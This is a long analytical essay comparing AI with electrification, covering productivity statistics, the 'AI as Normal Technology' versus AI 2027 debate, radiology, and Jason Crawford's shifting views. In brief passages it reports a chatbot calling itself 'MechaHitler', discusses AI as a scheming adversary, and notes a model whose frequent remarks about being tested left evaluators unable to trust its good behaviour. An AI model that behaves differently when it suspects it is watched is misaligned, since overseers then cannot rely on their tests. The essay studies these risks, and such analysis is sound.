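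People also had to learn how to design and run the new kind of factory. David stressed that they had to work out the details separately for many industries and places, which slowly built up a body of experienced architects and engineers. Managers had to reorganise the work too. David and Wright argue that a motor at each machine gave workers more room to specialise and use their own judgement. They also argue that dependable long-term employees became more valuable because a mistake could disrupt the whole flow of production.

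### The surge of the 1920s

For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929, according to David and Wright, it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth was faster than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Devine's figures show that output per unit of capital alone halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half over the next ten years.

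David and Wright give a second cause besides electricity: war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. Industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labour better. In a passage from his 2023 book, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4323* (2023), the economist Richard Langlois suggests that the growth owed more to America's tolerance for creative destruction, in which new firms and methods ruin old ones, than to electrification or the car.

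A more serious challenge is to the delay itself. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compares industries across large urban counties between 1890 and 1940. Electricity should have helped most where an industry used a lot of power and a hydroelectric plant stood nearby, so the paper measures the productivity gap between power-hungry industries and others in counties within 70 kilometres of a plant, and compares it with the same gap elsewhere. Near the plants, productivity in power-hungry industries was already growing faster by 1900. By 1920 it had grown about 10% more than in less power-hungry industries, relative to the same difference in counties without hydropower. Firms near the plants had also reorganised within ten years of getting electricity, buying more equipment and changing the mix of jobs.

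On this evidence, the gains were slow for the country as a whole but fast wherever power was cheap, which fits only part of David's account. If the main obstacle was the price of electricity, the difficulty of reorganising factories mattered less than he thought. But the study relies on censuses taken ten years apart, so "fast" means within about a decade.

### What the comparison predicts for AI

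If AI follows the same course, invention will be fast, reorganisation will be slow, and large productivity gains will come late. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on the same gap between invention and use in their case for the normal-technology view. An insurer that has AI draft its letters but still sends each one through the same three approvals is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and changed little else. The insurer saves some typing, but to gain much more it would have to reconsider who handles a claim, which steps need a person, and what its other employees should do.

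The hydropower result makes this prediction less certain. Factories could not get cheap electricity until power stations and long-distance lines were built, whereas any firm with an internet connection can use a leading AI model today. If limited supply caused most of the delay with electricity, AI should produce gains sooner. Those gains will take decades only if reorganisation was the main obstacle and is as hard now as it was then.

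In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson add that official statistics can make the wait look worse than it is. A firm adopting a general-purpose technology has to train people and design new procedures as well as buy equipment, and they point out that the national accounts mostly miss the value this work creates.

Suppose a firm can get AI for almost nothing and has 100 workers, who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year. In the first year, ten workers stop making goods to redesign the firm's procedures. The next year they go back to their old jobs, and the new procedures raise total output to $11 million.

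| | Goods produced | Recorded output per worker | True output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Reorganising | $9 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Afterwards | $11 million | $110,000 | $107,000 |

In the year of reorganising, recorded productivity falls by 10%. True productivity does not fall, because the ten workers have produced procedures worth $1 million, if we value their time at what they would otherwise have made. Afterwards, the statistics overstate productivity growth, because they count all the extra output as efficiency, although some of it is a return on the earlier investment. If the procedures last five years and ought to earn 10% a year, using them costs $300,000 in the first year, or $3,000 per worker, which the last column subtracts. Recorded productivity rises by 22%, while true productivity rises by 7%. On a graph, the error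 falls below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use stock prices to estimate this hidden investment. When a firm's market value rises by more than it has visibly invested, they treat the difference as a sign of assets missing from its accounts. The published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), estimates that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once such assets for computer hardware and software are counted. A revised abstract of the 2018 paper reports that AI's own effect was small but growing. The method depends on investors valuing firms correctly. If they were overconfident about AI, share prices would rise and the increase would look like hidden investment.

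### The figures for 2026

More than a billion people now use AI. American output per hour outside farming rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' December revision in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1%. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since 1947.

If AI follows the pattern of electricity, we would expect wide use and ordinary growth at this stage. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but about three of those seven years came before ChatGPT.

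The same figures would appear if AI were less useful than its admirers think. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors acknowledge this possibility in their account of slow growth, where they mention economists who consider the technology's promise unfounded. A J-curve looks like a disappointment in its early years, so anyone who expects gains can always say they are still coming.

However, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and in nonfinancial corporations it rose by 5.0% over the year. This could be the start of a surge that comes far sooner than electricity's did. It is too early to tell, because quarterly figures are erratic (the bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.6%) and the totals do not separate AI's effect from everything else in the economy. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year.

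National averages can hide rapid change in one sector. In the 1920s, factories were changing as fast as they ever had. According to the estimates David and Wright use, output per unit of labour and capital rose by 76% over the decade in manufacturing, but by only 22%, or about 2% a year, in the private economy as a whole.

AI is still very early by electricity's timetable. ChatGPT came out four years ago. Four years after Edison began selling power, about 250 of the first practical motors above one horsepower were running in American cities. AI has reached users much faster than that, but the comparison with electricity is about firms rebuilding their work around the technology, and most of what we can count is people using it. A sustained surge in productivity growth on the scale of the 1920s before about 2030 would be strong evidence that AI does not follow electricity's timetable. If productivity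 growth stays ordinary for another few years, we still won't be able to tell whether AI is slow to take effect or overrated.

### Whether AI can install itself

The main objection to the comparison is that AI might do much of its own installation, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory. The architects and engineers in David's account took years to learn their trade, and each could work on only a few plants at a time, which helps explain why the gains from electricity took so long. If an AI system learned to reorganise one insurer's claims department, its developer could run copies at every other insurer at once. Besides giving advice, an AI agent could rewrite the insurer's software, move its records, test the new arrangement and repair whatever broke.

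The history of electrification gives the objection some support. Devine describes how power companies found that customers needed help to benefit from unit drive. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. Its head of sales, Sarah Sheridan, used engineers to sell a complete service that included higher productivity. Companies like this helped unit drive spread, especially during the 1910s, though cheaper electricity also contributed.

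Others reply that expertise was only one bottleneck. Power companies had less success with firms that already generated their own electricity, because few owners would write off working equipment early. Free engineering could improve the plan for a new factory, but the old one still had value. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds large gains from electrifying and highlights finance and infrastructure in explaining why so many owners still didn't do it. An AI system might likewise draw up an excellent plan for a hospital, but somebody would still have to pay for it, get permission, accept the legal risk and persuade the doctors.

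This reply is strong for hospitals, power grids and factories, where buildings last for decades and rules limit what managers can change. It is much weaker for software and office work, where there is little equipment to scrap and AI can do more of the conversion. Incumbents that refuse to change can also lose to new companies. In the 1920s much of the gain came from new plants designed around electricity from the start, and founders could design new companies around AI in the same way.

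I think the objection is partly right. AI could undermine the lesson people draw from electricity without removing every bottleneck. If it cut a forty-year adjustment to ten years, the economy might go through much the same stages as before, but workers and governments would have far less time to respond.

### Recent uses of the comparison

Some recent writers use electricity to judge how large AI's effects will be and say little about their timing. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, published in September 2025 by a technology-policy think tank, places AI in a line of general-purpose technologies that includes electricity, motorised transport and digital computing. It lists what electricity brought, from lighting and refrigerators to radio and computers, and doubts that AI will match it. It also argues that AI's core ideas are many decades old and that recent progress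 came mostly from more data and computing power. It concludes that governments should respond to AI gradually, as they did to earlier technologies.

Neither argument settles whether AI is different in kind. A technology could matter less than electricity and still act in ways that electricity never did. Old ideas can produce something new once computers are powerful enough to use them. ITIF makes a better point when it says that people still have to oversee AI in nearly every complex field. That point is better because it is about what AI can do, and anyone can check it again as AI improves.

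Rikki Schlott (2026) appeals to history more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Schlott calls history a helpful guide to times that can feel unprecedented. According to the headline, technology makes lives better, not worse.

Electrification supports that view over the long run, but the early record for workers was mixed. Fiszbein and his co-authors find that electricity created more factory jobs than it destroyed, though the new jobs paid less on balance. The share of skilled craft workers shrank, and labour's share of income also fell, at least at first. Productivity rose in industries with small firms and in those with large ones, but employment grew only where firms were small.

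## The essay "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used the lesson of electricity to build a general account of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and released in April 2025, gave the normal-technology view its name. Both are Princeton computer scientists from outside the progress movement, but progress writers then adopted their phrase.

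In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a tool. They predict that people will stay in control of AI for the foreseeable future and that its largest effects on the economy and society will take decades. They recommend that governments treat it as they treated earlier general-purpose technologies and avoid drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never exist.

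"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The essay predicts that AI will change most jobs and that more and more of people's work will consist of directing and checking AI systems. It does not claim that progress will stop there, but compares asking what comes afterwards to asking someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution to foresee computers.

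"AI as Normal Technology" also makes an argument about safety, which is largely separate from its economic argument, so a reader could accept either one and reject the other. It argues that people can keep AI under control by auditing it, monitoring it and limiting what each system can reach, even if nobody solves alignment. For catastrophic risks it recommends resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks. It opposes keeping powerful AI in a few hands, arguing that this would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

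### Why the effects would be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, application and diffusion, which people often confuse. Invention produces new AI methods, application turns them into products (they call this step "innovation"), and diffusion brings the products into general use. In an example from Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an application, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

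Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides diffusion into early adoption and the deeper adaptation that follows. He gives each stage its own measure and its own obstacles:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Ability runs ahead of reliability |
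| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

A good result at one stage is only weak evidence of success at the next. Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

Self-driving cars show how slow the second stage can be. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars had to practise on real roads, so each round could be only a little more ambitious than the last, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy.

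As evidence about early adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their own survey of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, a tool from the medical software company Epic had seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms.

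"AI as Normal Technology" also distinguishes whether people use AI from how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

The boldest claim in "AI as Normal Technology" is that AI's effects would stay slow "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". The paper argues that most of the limits lie outside the AI system, in regulations, habits and organisations, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For this reason, the paper gives self-improvement little space. But better AI could remove some of the obstacles the paper describes. It could be more reliable, and it could shorten a learning curve by teaching its users or doing the task for them, though it can't by itself change who is liable when a patient dies. The prediction that the effects will take decades depends on most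 of the delay coming from obstacles that better AI alone can't remove.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure the intelligence of different species on one scale, so they reject the common picture among people who expect superintelligence, which puts other animals near the bottom, humans higher up and future AI far above. They argue that AI's effects depend instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, people owe their power mainly to their tools, which now include AI, so better AI makes people more capable too.

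The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly distinguishes intelligence from power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) writes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, as some people define it, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

The distinction is sound, since a brilliant machine doesn't automatically get a budget or an army. But it is less reassuring than it seems, because Stalin controlled a country without superhuman intelligence, and an AI system could too if people gave it enough authority. Vitalik Buterin worries that competition will push companies and armies to give AI this kind of power by handing over more and more decisions. The question then becomes how much people will let AI do, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say it should be.

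"AI as Normal Technology" also makes two testable predictions. The first is that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. The second is that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The paper argues that in both cases chance determines much of the outcome and people are already close to the limit of what anyone can do. Chess is different because sheer computation gives a machine a decisive advantage.

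### How progress writers used the essay

Derek Thompson is a journalist who wrote *Abundance*, a book about why America should build more, with Ezra Klein. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls the essay "one of the best and wisest pieces of writing" on AI that he has seen. He uses it to compare AI's troubles with those of earlier technologies and industries. Railways produced financial bubbles, Standard Oil became a monopoly, engines displaced farm workers, and meatpacking and coal mining were dangerous until they were adequately regulated. He thought the evidence of May 2026 mostly fitted the essay's view, since economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%.

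He then asks what would follow if the essay were wrong, and answers that AI would improve itself. Earlier technologies could not do this. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". As evidence that AI will be able to, he cites a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance of self-improvement arriving by 2028 at 60%.

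Klein interviewed Narayanan that October, in *The Ezra Klein Show*'s *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), and introduced the essay as extremely influential. A piece from the publisher O'Reilly uses the essay to argue that the pace of adoption sets the pace of change, whatever happens in the laboratories. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, goes further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) and finds people's adoption of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring.

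The word "normal" also has critics who don't expect superintelligence. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) treats the word as a rhetorical choice and refuses to accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves now think "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title, though it would have hidden what they were arguing against.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten, according to the fuller quotation in Inside Story. Ten years have now passed. Radiology is a good test because the images are digital and much of the work is spotting patterns in them.

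In September 2025 Deena Mousa examined the result in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an article for the progress movement's magazine, *Works in Progress*. American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices. Training programmes nevertheless offered a record 1,208 places for new radiologists that year, 4% more than in 2024. Average pay was $520,000, over 48% higher than in 2015, and more posts were vacant than ever.

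Mousa gives three causes and then adds a fourth.

The first is that the models do worse in hospitals than in tests. Most look for a single condition in a single type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a day's work. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model is used on scans from a hospital it wasn't trained on. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Doctors can also rely too heavily on software. In a 2004 trial, breast specialists who used an early detection program found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group looking at the same images without it found 68%.

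Rules and insurance are the second cause. An AI tool that reads scans without a doctor must meet a much higher standard than one that assists a doctor, and many malpractice insurers won't cover it. Third, reading images is only part of the job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found it took up 36% of radiologists' time. One of Mousa's readers objected that the remainder included meals, teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists never perform, so the share spent reading images is probably higher for a typical radiologist.

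The fourth cause is demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists worked faster. At Vancouver General Hospital, for instance, their productivity on CT scans rose by 98% within a year. But doctors responded by ordering more scans, and between 2000 and 2008 imaging per insured American patient rose by 60%.

The trend continued in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that radiologists earn $571,000 on average, up 9% in a year, and that 7,469 posts were open in May. The number of practising radiologists in America has grown by about 10% in ten years. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, still pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Some radiologists find that AI adds to their work. One says in Issue Number One's *AI promised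 productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) that it forces him to make more decisions every day.

Hinton has since said that he meant only the analysis of images, and on that he may have been close. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, and also that the number of radiologists should grow by 26% or more over the next three decades. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, thinks the forecast about image analysis was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside it.

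The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor, though less than the headline figures suggest. They predict slow effects even from very capable AI, so if radiologists kept their jobs because the models were poor, the case shows only that weak AI has little effect. Narayanan says in his slides that radiologists' prospects don't seem to depend on any identified ability in which they beat AI, which is hard to reconcile with Mousa's first cause. The rules, the other tasks and the growth in demand are better evidence for the thesis, because they would have protected radiologists from good models as well.

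Those protections also vary by job. Mousa's own counterexample is content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Each decision carries little risk, and no law requires a licensed moderator to sign it. Even in medicine, the barriers can be overcome. IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage, already works without a doctor reading the image, and its maker covers the clinic's losses if the software makes a mistake.

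### The reply from AI Futures

Two weeks before the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Readers treated the essay and the scenario as rivals. The group answered that summer with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario.

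Alexander first objects that the essay looks at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital had to hold meetings, sign contracts and train its staff to use sepsis software, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He thinks AI spreads this easily because it resembles a person, so a lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal. His example of recklessness is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owner took it down briefly, and people went on asking it for facts after it returned.

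Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in September with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which argues that deployment isn't the same as diffusion. A company can give millions of people a new ability overnight, but few of them may use it. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. They also cite a medical association's survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

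The gap between 76% and 12% probably reflects differences in the questions more than differences between the doctors. "Used it for a clinical decision" can include doctors who did so only once, and a second opinion on a diagnosis is only one kind of clinical decision. Neither number measures how much patients' treatment changed.

Each side is right about a different kind of effect. The boldest users matter most for risk, because one careless user can be enough to cause a disaster. Productivity depends more on the typical user, since an economy grows when ordinary firms change how they work. Payment rules also limit what even the boldest American radiologist can do, because Medicare won't pay for a scan that only a machine has read.

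Alexander's forecast depends on AI companies, governments and armed forces moving quickly, rather than on ordinary firms doing so. AI companies face little regulation and are unusually good at using their own products. "AI as Normal Technology" is weakest on these three groups, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis and take most of their examples of slow adoption from hospitals, courts and roads.

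The main disagreement is over self-improvement. AI Futures expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years of mid-2025 and to become capable enough to overcome most obstacles, if necessary by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment of take-off. Alexander accepts that the change would be gradual but denies that this makes it slow, comparing it to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

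Self-driving cars took decades to develop, but Alexander points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He infers that no law of nature held the cars back, and that future AI might need far less practice. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles replied that learners may already have much of the ability they need built in, so the comparison could make human learning look more efficient than it is. This weakens the example, but Alexander's argument requires only that AI could someday learn from less data than it does now.

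He also disputes the limit on forecasting. He argues that anyone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but researchers later found amateurs who did better, and teams of those amateurs did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will keep improving because AI will help them. That could make their prediction impossible to disprove, since any advance in AI would also raise the human score. A fair test would use their original wording and allow the human team only simple tools.

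Alexander thinks auditing and monitoring will work well as safety measures while AI is about as capable as people. He compares them to ordinary computer security, which is adequate against common criminals. But a spy agency facing a hostile state also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal, and he thinks very capable AI would put its owners in that position.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true danger might be zero. In response, Alexander cites Tyler Cowen's March 2020 description of two ways of thinking about the coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of cases, while "base-raters" noted that the world seldom changes fast and that predicting a pandemic required several unproven assumptions. Cowen leaned towards the growthers. One example can't show that growthers are usually right, as Alexander half admits by mentioning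 the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. But it does show that past false alarms were a poor guide on an occasion when the conditions for disaster were visible.

### Common ground

The two groups met at a workshop in July 2025 and spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they firmly disagreed, but found none. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

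They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. Strong AGI means systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do practically everything people can do faster and more cheaply. Until then, someone whose task AI takes over can usually move to another, and research speeds up only modestly because some other step becomes the bottleneck. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology, because it would also be better than people at moving to the new tasks.

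This concession settles much of the argument over whether AI is different in kind. Both sides accept that AI could become able to do nearly everything a person can, and that the lessons of history would then no longer hold. They disagree about when and how this will happen. The three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can't reach that point in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from real events at the pace they happen, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

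The signatories also agree on a good deal of policy. They say that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous.

Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Because they share these predictions, a failed one wouldn't show which side is right about the long run.

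### Whether either view can lose

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the September guide that their thesis was "almost tautological" to many readers and a "very weak claim". They added that a breakthrough announced the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it, just as disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 shouldn't make anyone less so. Their reason is that the thesis is about how AI's abilities lead to effects, and a new model is evidence only about abilities. But the thesis will look empty to its opponents if no new model could count against it.

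Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that the only part of "AI as Normal Technology" that still holds is a truism. An incident that year involving software agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, prompted his argument.

Whether Casper is right depends on which claim counts as the thesis. Hardly anyone denies that AI affects the world when people use it and that institutions influence how they use it. AI Futures accepts this for AI short of strong AGI. If Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that, Casper's description is fair. But they also claim that transformation will take decades, and that the external limits would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. Neither of these claims is a truism, since each could turn out false.

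The second of them has weakened over time. In the guide's main text, the framework holds "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement", though according to a footnote the whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. By July 2026 the exception was part of the main claim. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to AI researchers in Seoul, calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gives self-improvement as his example. He still denies that anything a company achieves in its laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work.

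He and Kapoor accept that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade of the joint statement, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". They also plan to look for early signs of this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research group that will test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In its first trial, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

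In *But AI is Different* (2026), the Effective Altruism Forum user AgentMa makes a similar charge against the AI-is-different view. AgentMa writes that when someone points out that people have controlled dangerous groups before, or that firms still need programmers, the answer is always that a sufficiently intelligent system would be different. Evidence from present-day AI can't count against this claim, because the claim is about a later system that nobody has described precisely enough to rule anything out. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

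This accurately describes a habit of argument, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, since a future system might differ in the way its believers say. Another forum user, Vivek S, replied that history is a good guide to how fast AI will spread but a poor one to whether it will automate all mental work, because AI has a much clearer way to do that than electricity or television did.

AI Futures gives dates, which make the view easier to test. If AI hasn't begun to improve itself by the middle of 2035, the group's central forecast will have failed. But when the group published AI 2027, its forecasters' medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031, and seven months later they had moved each one back by two to four years. They did so in response to events and to improvements in their model, as forecasters should, but if they keep postponing the dates, the forecast can never be tested.

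The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks both conclusions are close to tautologies. If AI can outperform people at everything they can do, no jobs will be left; otherwise, some will. For theahura, the only real question is whether AI's abilities will keep spreading until they cover everything. The blogger sees no reason why they wouldn't, because a company can always pay people to let it record a task and then train a model on the recordings.

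Radiology shows why the first half isn't quite a tautology. As long as Medicare pays only licensed doctors to read scans, some radiologists will have work even if a machine can do all of it. A government can keep such a rule for as long as voters and hospitals accept the cost.

Economic statistics don't yet show which side is right. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the fast uptake of AI suggests weak barriers, but its small effect so far suggests either strong barriers or a delay like electricity's. AI Futures would add that productivity figures from before strong AGI can't be used to predict what happens after it, and Narayanan and Kapoor have more or less agreed.

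## Jason Crawford's changing answer, 2023 to 2026

Jason Crawford is the progress movement's best-known organiser. He runs the Roots of Progress Institute, and his newsletter had more than 55,000 subscribers when he published *2025 in review* (2025). Since 2023 he has likened AI to an intelligent enemy, an ordinary risky technology, and the invention of farming. Comparing AI to an enemy would put him among those who think it is different in kind, and calling it ordinary would put him near Narayanan and Kapoor. The comparison with farming doesn't fit neatly into either camp.

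### An intelligent adversary

In March 2023, in *Four lenses on AI risks* on The Roots of Progress, Crawford put AI into several classes at once. One was software, and he thought AI was bound to have bugs because all software does and because AI is so complex that people can only train it.

Later that year he drafted an essay on whether AI will kill everyone, posted it for comment, and decided not to publish it as it stood. He used the writer Charles Mann's labels, calling people who think the danger is great enough to justify slowing or stopping AI "prophets" and those who disagree "wizards". Crawford took the prophets seriously because most of them like technology, and because the failure of earlier doomsayers doesn't show that the prophets are wrong about AI.

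He then asked what could be different this time. Humanity has coped with famine, floods, wild animals and bacteria because it is intelligent and nature isn't. An AI that turned against humanity would be its first intelligent adversary, able to make plans and carry them out.

The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, given the right knowledge. Crawford pointed out that the more someone believes this about humans, the more they should worry about anything non-human that gains the same ability. This complicates optimists' usual answer to a warning, that people will solve the problem, because the AI would be solving problems too.

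"For the first time" is true only of humanity as a whole. Individual peoples have always faced intelligent adversaries in other peoples, and many lost. Crawford compared AI to the Western empires that overran other civilisations, and to the early humans who displaced the Neanderthals. If he was right about AI as an adversary, the history of technology is a poor guide to it, but the history of conquest may be useful.

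### Why he would proceed anyway

Crawford still thought people should go ahead with caution. He argued that empires won through the accumulated results of intelligence, such as science, weapons and wealth, and that a new AI would have none of these. One reader replied that an AI with internet access would start with everything people have written down. It would also start in data centres people had built for it, so it might not need to accumulate much on its own.

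He also doubted that a rogue AI would succeed at its first attempt, since even geniuses rarely do, and he expected people to learn from its failure. Another reader thought developers would patch the fault and carry on until some later AI succeeded. That objection is about how companies behave, so a cleverer safety test wouldn't answer it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person predicting AI doom, compares the danger to an asteroid whose path anyone can calculate. Crawford replied that orbits are simple and well understood, while AI is neither. Crawford's reply, like Tyler Cowen's agnosticism, can't show that AI is safe, but it is a fair answer to someone who is certain of doom.

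His last reason was how large the benefits could be. An AI powerful enough to destroy humanity could also provide cheap clean energy and cure every disease, and everyone now alive will die anyway unless somebody cures ageing. He said that if an alien fleet passed by, he would want to meet it, and would risk civilisation to do so unless it showed signs of hostility. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the largest chance of catastrophe a person would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions their "Faust parameter". Aaronson's own might be as high as 2%, and Crawford sympathised.

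About 60 million people die each year. A 2% chance of AI killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 160 million expected deaths, or less than three years' worth. Someone who cared only about people now alive could accept that risk if it brought forward the end of disease and ageing by three years. At Scott Alexander's estimate of 33%, it would have to come 44 years sooner. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept much less risk, and waiting looks better if the delay would make AI safer.

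### "Like any new technology"

By June 2024, Crawford's summary no longer mentioned the adversary. In his exchange with Collier, he wrote that AI, "like any new technology, creates risk", and that people should find the risks and reduce them. He had similarly answered a question recorded in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*, where he called safety mostly a job for the people who develop and deploy a technology.

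Crawford backed thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and company policies that require stronger safeguards for stronger models. He also wanted better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them. He opposed any new agency whose approval AI systems would need before release, especially one that demanded proof of safety. He also opposed licences for chips or training runs, and a global system to track them.

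Crawford defended AI but explicitly rejected the idea that progress is all or nothing, which Zvi Mowshowitz had suspected other optimists of believing. He agreed that people should steer towards safer technologies, but complained that those who call for this seldom explain how to do it in a particular field. Collier mentioned that the philosopher Nick Bostrom once thought people might need to build advanced AI sooner, to protect themselves from tiny self-replicating machines. Crawford took this as a sign that it is hard to know in advance which technology is the dangerous one.

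Collier had a good reply to Crawford's doubts about prediction. She said most arguments about AI risk start from existing systems and look years or decades ahead, so refusing to estimate the risk amounts to claiming that nobody can foresee anything about AI's progress.

Crawford's favourite model for AI safety was Underwriters Laboratories, an organisation that fire insurers set up to test electrical products, and he compared it to METR, a group that tests AI models. The comparison works for an AI that simply has faults, but less well for the adversary he had described a year earlier, since some models, as Toner mentioned, notice when they are being tested. In February 2026 Crawford passed on an example. Apollo Research, another testing group, had declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model remarked so often on possibly being in a test that its good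 behaviour proved little.

### A fourth age

Crawford's third answer is in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a series of essays he finished in 2025. MIT Press expects to publish it as a book in early 2027. In one of the essays, *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford sorts inventions by how much they change. A new machine tool is a small improvement, while electric power, a general-purpose technology, is a large one. He argues that a very few inventions reorganise civilisation by changing how people produce things, and he thinks AI is the best candidate to be the next.

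| Age | Basic technology | Length | Yearly growth of the world economy |
|---|---|---|---|
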